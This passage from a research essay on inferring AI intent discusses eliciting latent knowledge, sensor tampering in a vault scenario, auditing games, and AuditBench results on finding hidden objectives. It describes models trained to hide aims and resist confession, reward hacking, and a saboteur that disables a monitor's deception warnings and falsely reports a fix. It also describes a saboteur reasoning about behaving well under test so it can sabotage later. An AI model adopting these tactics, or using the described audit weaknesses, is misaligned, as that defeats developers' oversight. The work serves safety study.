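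Stated beliefs have the same problem. *Confident at the moment of action* covers a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing whichever piece secretly holds royal status, and the opponent can secretly transfer that status to another piece. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a move and its probabilities for where the royal piece was. It made 62 captures in which it gave the captured piece more than a 50% chance of being royal, and it was right once. Over all its captures, its Brier score was about seven times worse than that of a uniform guess over the opponent's pieces.

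The model's stated beliefs usually justified these captures, since they implied a better than even chance of winning at once, and other moves were unlikely to do better. If the beliefs were sincere, the model was like the mistaken agent, with little regret but very poor judgment. But it gave the probabilities and the move in the same reply, so it may have chosen a capture first and then named that piece as the likely royal one. A credence decoded before the model settled on a move would help to distinguish these explanations, whereas game results wouldn't, because a model that chose its moves first could still win.

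### Slips and motives

An agent with an accurate credence and good aims can still choose badly because it hasn't worked out what to do. The resulting regret would not be evidence of bad intent.

Wu and colleagues allowed for this by giving their simulated animal some randomness. It chose each action with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{EU_a/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{EU_{a'}/\tau}}$$

where EUₐ is the value the agent expects from action *a*, and a larger τ means more random choices. They set τ to 0.2. A loyal agent with that much randomness and a credence of 0.55 would pick treatment A 32% of the time, although A is worse by 0.15. With a credence of 0.1, where A is worse by 0.6, it would do so only 5% of the time. One choice with a regret of 0.15 therefore proves little, while a few with a regret of 0.6 would be hard to put down to slips.

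A loyal agent's random errors should also occur in both directions. With a credence of 0.85, the same loyal agent would wrongly pick B 32% of the time, while an equally random disloyal agent with a fee worth 0.4 would pick B only 6% of the time.

Researchers can also give the agent more time to think. If its bad choices then disappear, as GPT-5.5's did on the simple problems set by Sun and colleagues, limited computation probably caused them. A disloyal agent would keep choosing A after more thought, and might do so more consistently.

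### Comparing candidate utilities

Even a persistent, one-sided regret may only mean that the researchers have misjudged what the principal wants. Pitkow warns in an interview, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), that researchers may not have found the right reason for an animal's behaviour. His group therefore compares a family of artificial agents, each of which would act optimally in a different world, to find the one that best matches what the animal did.

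The same approach can work for utilities. Suppose treatment B requires daily injections, and an agent with a decoded credence of 0.55 keeps prescribing A. It may be doing so for a fee worth 0.4. Or it may know that its patients dread injections so much that B is worth only 0.3 to them, in which case it is loyal and the researchers' figure of 0.7 is wrong. Both explanations predict the same choice at every credence, so researchers could separate them by changing the situation but not by editing the agent's belief.

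| What the agent cares about | Usual case | Without the fee | B given as a tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | B | B | B |
| Health and the burden of injections | A | A | B |
| Health and the fee | A | B | A |

The comparison still works if the agent makes a few mistakes. Suppose the researchers remove the fee and the agent picks A for eight of ten patients, each with a decoded credence of 0.55. With τ at 0.2, an agent that cares about injections would pick A 78% of the time, and an agent that wanted the fee would now pick A 32% of the time. The agent's ten choices are therefore about 128 times as likely if it cares about injections as if it wanted the fee. The agent that looked disloyal was probably serving its patients better than it would have by relying on the researchers' own figures.

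Developers can also state the utility themselves and check whether the agent adopts it. Smolin and Wilder did this by comparing models' choices with the thresholds in the models' instructions. They suggest that such behavioural work can specify what interpretability researchers should look for in a model's activity, much as inverse rational control does for brains.

A comparison can rank only the explanations that researchers include. If the agent's real motive is missing, one of the others may still fit the agent's behaviour much better than the rest, so researchers should also check that the top-ranked explanation predicts new choices well. Adding candidates makes it less likely that the real motive is missing, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits some combination of aims and planning errors. Researchers therefore need other grounds for excluding most candidates,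 such as knowledge of how the agent was trained.

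## A Go program asked about the board: would honest answers reveal intent?

Even if developers could train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about the world, they might not learn what it is trying to do. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself, is a useful test case because it plays far better than any human. A reader of the original report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) asked what a solution would look like for such a program, and whether the solution could expose a version that someone had sabotaged by training it to play bad moves in certain circumstances or by rewarding it for slightly the wrong thing.

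Paul Christiano liked the example, but he expected an honest AlphaZero to explain only what it knew about the board, including the positions it had considered in its search, and not why it had chosen a move. He doubted that anyone could detect the sabotage this way.

### What questions about the board can reveal

Christiano may have been too pessimistic about some kinds of sabotage. AlphaZero's neural network both suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Suppose the program plays a move that it estimates has a 55% chance of winning, after considering another that it estimates at 62%. If it reports both estimates honestly, we only need to ask about the board to learn its regret by its own beliefs, which is the seven percentage points it gave up.

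If the saboteur corrupted the estimates instead, the program might honestly report a 62% chance of winning after a terrible move. It would then be like the mistaken agent, and its answers wouldn't show that somebody had planted the mistake. The reader also suggested a harder version, in which investigators can examine only the part of the program that suggests moves. That part may contain no estimate of the chance of winning.

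Even when we can see the regret, we may not know its cause. The program might have given up seven points because of a bug, a habit or a goal of losing.

The questions Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask in the vault were likewise about the world, not the AI's aims. For the Go program, Christiano wanted fairly weak amateurs to provide the training answers, so that the program would know many things its teachers couldn't check. But these would still be facts about the game, such as whether a group of stones can survive.

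### The case that honest answers are enough

Someone who gets honest answers about the consequences of a plan may not need to know the intent behind it. If the owner of the vault learns that the camera no longer shows the real room, they can reject the plan without understanding anything else about the AI. Or suppose a hospital asks the disloyal agent how likely its patient is to tolerate treatment A, and the agent honestly answers 0.5. The hospital can work out that treatment B is better and overrule the agent without knowing about the fee.

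An agent's future behaviour is a fact about the world, so investigators can ask about that too. The loyal, callous and disloyal agents all prescribe A to their present patients when B is worth 0.7, but investigators could tell them apart by asking a few more questions if the agents answered honestly.

| Question | Loyal | Callous | Disloyal, with a fee worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this patient to tolerate A? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
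| Which treatment is better for this patient? | A | B | B |
| What would you prescribe if the chance were 0.5? | B | A | A |
| What would you prescribe at 0.5 if A carried no fee? | B | A | B |

None of these questions is explicitly about motives, but the answers about hypothetical cases still reveal what each agent cares about if it can predict its own behaviour.

Sam Marks argues, more ambitiously, that anyone very optimistic about ELK should also be optimistic about *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying an objective we would be happy for an AI to pursue. An AI that predicts people well presumably has a model of what they value. If developers could elicit that model, they could turn it into a utility function and train another AI to maximise it. They wouldn't have to teach human values separately, which Marks thinks is harder than training an accurate predictor.

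Marks doesn't expect this plan to work as it stands, because human values are much more complicated and vague than the question of whether somebody has tampered with a sensor. He argues that the more kinds of question ELK can handle, the closer developers come to being able to specify a good objective. That seems right, but how much the argument establishes depends on how capable a version of ELK it assumes.

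Christiano and colleagues hope a weaker version is enough. They imagine an AI called Cakey, which receives a score from 1 to 10 for each cake it bakes. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10. The developers want Cakey's knowledge without its goal. They would search for the knowledge that makes superb cakes possible and use ELK to connect it to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive. People with AI assistants would then score predicted futures, and the developers would train a new AI on those scores. Christiano and colleagues think much of the plan's difficulty lies in ELK.

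The people giving the scores would not need to know what is ultimately good. Someone could compare two possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and choose which of them should make the next decision. The chosen version would pick a successor in the same way, and so on, until one was wise enough to judge the distant future. Small errors could accumulate. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

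A system trained on a good objective may still not pursue it. Researchers call this separate problem *inner alignment*. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained on their scores might behave well during training and seek power afterwards. They expect methods that solve ELK to help, because both problems require training to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that scores equally well. This is plausible, but they also describe ELK as "much narrower" than alignment.

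### When the planner knows more than the predictor

The vault AI has a predictor and a separate planner, which chooses actions. *Is ELK enough?*, a post about joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, argues that the predictor could give perfectly honest answers and still be wrong about the diamond.

Suppose a plan feeds false data to every sensor, so that each one permanently shows what it would have shown if nothing had happened. From then on, the real diamond makes no difference to what the camera shows. An efficient predictor might stop tracking it and use the internal variable that had represented it for the diamond in the false picture. If the owner asked whether the diamond was safe, the honest reporter would look up that variable and say yes, even if a thief had taken the real one.

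The owner could instead ask whether anyone had tampered with the sensors. The predictor would know, because otherwise it couldn't safely ignore the real diamond. But the post also describes a plan that builds a second AI, cleverer than the predictor. The predictor can expect the camera footage to keep looking normal without foreseeing what the second AI will do, just as an amateur can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without foreseeing his moves. It may therefore have no belief about tampering, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. In each case some question would reveal the problem, but the owner might not think of it.

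One reply in the discussion was that an AI can't plot with facts it doesn't know. This is a good reply if no part of the AI knows them, but the part that chooses the plan may know something that the predictor doesn't. A commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text.

The same commenter suggested building the planner, the predictor and the reporter as small branches of one network, so that they share nearly all the relevant knowledge. Developers could also feed the planner's internal activity directly to the reporter. The post's author agreed that the examples would not apply to such a system and concluded that the argument is really about ELK without access to the planner.

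Access to the planner matters for belief-relative alignment too. Suppose a medical agent's planner, which chooses treatments, has a credence of 0.5 that the patient will tolerate A, while a separate predictor has a credence of 0.9. A reporter attached to the predictor would honestly report 0.9, so a disloyal agent would pass the alignment check.

A planner can also cause harm without knowing anything. Another commenter described a planner that tries many sequences of actions and keeps the one the reporter rates best. Suppose one plan in 10,000 makes the predictor lose track of the diamond, and such plans get the highest rating. A search through 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of including one, while a search through 100,000 almost certainly includes one and will choose it. No part of this system believes the diamond is in danger, so the system could satisfy the belief-relative standard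 and still lose the diamond.

### What narrow questions leave out

Honest answers to ordinary questions may also fail to reveal harms that people can't recognise. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips and chooses a ten-second advertisement for that purpose. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer has been safe and well fed and sees nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag the advertisement, because it can't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

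The proposed solution is to compare this viewer with possible versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. If nearly all of those versions think that making paperclips is a poor use of a life, the actual viewer's enthusiasm is suspect, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

This requires the AI to answer questions about how the world might have gone, including what other agents might have done. Christiano and colleagues think that could remain an open problem after ELK is solved. The comparison could also mislead. If people would slowly lose their minds in most unfamiliar atmospheres, averaging over possible atmospheres would make madness look normal. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the conditions in which humans have historically lived.

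The principal's utility raises a similar problem. An agent might report honest credences about every medical fact and still not know how much its patient dreads the daily injections that B requires. The hospital can easily fill this gap by asking the patient. This is harder when an AI system plans for millions of people over decades, because they may not yet know what they would want. To judge such plans by the AI's own beliefs, we would need to elicit what it believes about people's values. Marks's argument depends on broad questions like this, which narrow ELK avoids.

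### Does a system know its own aims?

The table of honest answers assumed that each agent could predict what it would do without the fee, but an agent may not know this. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts", so a deceptive system may not contain a thought about deceiving anyone. If the disloyal agent was rewarded in training whenever the manufacturer paid, it may have learned to prescribe A whenever the records offer an excuse, without representing the fee at all. It could then honestly answer that the fee had not influenced it.

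ELK is meant to elicit only what a system knows, and training mainly teaches a system what helps with its task. A program that predicts camera footage has little need to know its own motives. An agent that makes long plans needs to anticipate its own later decisions, so it is more likely to know something about its motives. Christiano and colleagues also expect long-term planners to consider, at least implicitly, what they would do in different circumstances.

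But an agent may know that it will prescribe A without knowing why. "Did you prescribe A because of the fee?" is a question about causes. Friedl and colleagues excluded such questions from their theorem, so even their definition of an honest answer would have to be extended to cover this one.

Investigators can partly avoid this problem by asking the agent for its credences and inferring its motive themselves. If the agent honestly reports a credence of 0.5 and picks A, they can see its regret even if it doesn't understand its own behaviour. This works less well if the fee has also distorted the agent's beliefs, because the agent may then sincerely report 0.9.

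An agent could also avoid forming an inconvenient belief, for example by never opening the laboratory result. The hospital could give the result to a copy of the agent and ask what it implies. The answer would show what the agent could easily have known, which would help the hospital decide whether to trust it. Even with ELK, the prescription would still be excusable under the belief-relative formula.

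There is some evidence that honesty about facts can extend to aims. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. Afterwards, the models were more likely to confess details of their hidden objectives when interrogated in sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. This is encouraging evidence that a solution to ELK might also reveal intent. However, a model that admits an error is already talking about its own conduct, so the step from there to honesty about motives is smaller than the step from honest answers about Go stones.

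Honest estimates also wouldn't show whether the Go program used them to choose its moves. If its moves conflict with its estimates, the owner has found a problem, whatever the cause. If the moves match the estimates, the program might be trying to win, or it might be following a habit that happens to suit this position. The owner could ask what it would play in other positions, but would then have to check those answers against how it actually plays.

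### Searching for a hidden objective

Investigators can also look for aims directly. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and others at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, using a model they had trained to have an objective and keep it secret. The objective involved *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in ways the developers don't intend. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

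This was possible partly because a model may hide something in its replies and reveal it elsewhere. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, but auditors can make it write the user's next message instead. Its training to keep a secret may not carry over to that role.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reran the 2025 game with AI agents as the auditors, because four teams are too few to show which methods work best and no team can replay the game without already knowing the answer. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and agents often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

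Access to the model's internal activity and training data seems to have mattered a great deal, since Anthropic found that examining the first and searching the second were key to winning. An outside auditor might have neither. In one run, the agent found signs in the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic also used this game to develop its agents, so 42% may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar model.

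### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A larger test gave less support to tools that look inside a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a wish to make users emotionally attached. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

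| Tool that the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's replies had to begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a second model generated the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, it did no better than with ordinary chat. One of the models praised everything that Anthropic researchers did but treated other people normally. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and from this the agent learned whom to imitate.

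Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation because they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. A confession is therefore weak evidence of a bad aim unless something else confirms it. The other methods of examining internal activity helped with some models and slightly hurt with others. Sometimes the agent missed the right clue when a tool provided it. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, one tool highlighted features about the format of competitive programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

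The agents' success depended more on how the researchers had planted the behaviour than on most of the tools. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on average with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Perhaps the documents gave models a description of themselves to reveal, which the demonstrations did not. An aim that emerged by accident in training might also lack a description, in which case the lower figure would be the better guide.

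Finding nothing can therefore be very weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that follow-up tests eliminate all the auditor's wrong guesses. If the audit catches 22% of hidden aims, finding nothing reduces the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 8%. The best tool caught 87% on the easiest models, which would reduce the probability to about 1.5%. With a real model, the auditor wouldn't know which rate applies.

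Auditors may have failed on some test models because those models did not reliably show the behaviours they were supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The paper's auditing method, which involves retraining a model while limiting which parameters can change, worked on all seven.

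### From a behaviour to an aim

Even a successful audit may identify a behaviour without revealing the intent behind it. One group of AuditBench models is sceptical of specific laws to regulate AI. The agent identified this in one of 16 investigations of one such model with ordinary chat, and in 14 with one of the tools for examining internal activity. But a model might argue against a law because it believes the law would do harm, or because it wants AI companies to escape oversight. Honest answers about the world would help distinguish these motives. If the model expected the law to save lives at little cost and still argued against it, the auditor would have good reason to suspect its intent.

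Sometimes a model states its aim in its private reasoning. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then studied the results and identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but the totals obscured it because even the benign models often misbehaved.

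In one conversation, someone asked a saboteur to fix repeated crashes in a program that monitored other AI systems. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the problem. Most auditors would find this suspicious without reading the saboteur's reasoning.

In another, an employee ordered a saboteur to release a model outside the company and cited an emergency override. The saboteur reasoned that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the release might cause a security incident. It also considered that this might be a test, in which case refusing would earn trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the company's documents, found no such override, and refused, as a loyal model would have. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained their saboteurs to hide their intentions from auditors,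 and a saboteur that hid them might have left only the refusal on record.
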